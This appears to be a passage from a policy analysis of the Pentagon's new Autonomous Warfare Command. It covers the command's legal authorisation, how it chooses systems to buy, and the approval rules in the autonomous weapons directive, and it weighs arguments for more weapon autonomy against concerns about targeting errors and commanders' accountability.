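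*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set deadlines for West's team to send instructions to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. It is less clear what the command needs from Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation by law. The National Law Review argues that the president can create one under an existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as he did with Space Command. It adds that the commander would need the Senate's approval and that the special buying powers Hegseth wants might need a new law. The Senate committee's draft bill includes a similar command for robotic systems.

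Published descriptions of the command concern how quickly and cheaply it can buy crewless systems, and its mission statement does not mention human control. That is unsurprising for a body meant to supply equipment, but its way of choosing systems could make the directive harder to follow. In a letter of 19 October, West and his deputy wrote that competitions, exercises and "combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

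Under the directive, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon for service before operational use, even if the weapon is still a prototype. Exercises do not require this approval. If West's team wants to learn from combat which autonomous weapons work, it will need the approval or a waiver before the first one is used.

### The argument over more autonomy

Supporters of more autonomy mainly cite jamming, speed and rivals' progress. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, makes all three arguments with examples from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides.

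Most drones depend on a link to an operator, and many become useless if the enemy cuts it. This is a strong argument for letting a weapon complete an attack without an operator, and it was DARPA's reason for developing the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. It is a weaker argument for letting the weapon select its target, because the directive already lets a semi-autonomous drone finish an attack on a target that an operator has picked. Jamming justifies letting the weapon select one only when the operator could not find a target before the link failed.

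The argument from speed is strongest in missile defence, which the directive largely exempts from the senior review. For attacks, the argument is partly about staffing. Bondar and Mande estimate that it takes three to six people for one small drone to hit a target, which no army can sustain with thousands of drones at once. Letting one person supervise many drones would solve this, but that person would know much less about each target.

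Bondar and Mande are less consistent about rivals. They write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The more cautious claim is safer to rely on. Bondar and Mande want the United States to start experimenting now in its own training areas, which the directive already allows without senior approval.

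However, they argue that the directive should be extended rather than weakened, to cover the software that assigns targets to weapons, because that software may soon select and engage targets as the directive defines those terms. Under the present text, a network of AI agents could choose a target and pass it to an ordinary missile, and officials could disagree about whether the network or the missile was an autonomous weapon. Their proposal would remove that ambiguity, but its broadest version, which covers any software whose actions can lead to destruction, might include programs that only sort intelligence reports.

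Critics worry first about errors. In March or April 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. Bloomberg's article does not connect the strike with AI. Several targeting specialists told its reporters that more AI might prevent such mistakes, for example by automatically checking targets against public maps. In that example, people would still make the decision and software would check it. If software also makes the decision, one wrong database entry can send many weapons to the wrong building before anyone notices.

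The memorandum's accountability clause does little to answer the critics, because it holds commanders responsible for obligations on free speech, privacy and unlawful surveillance and does not mention attacks. The targeting doctrine is clearer. It makes commanders responsible for the timing and effects of operations in their area and for obeying the law of war. Commanders can reasonably answer for sending a weapon into an area, but it is harder to blame them for what it hit if they never saw the alternatives and the software kept no record of why it rejected them. The target selection records the Senate committee proposed would at least let investigators find out whether the mistake was in the order, the database or the software.
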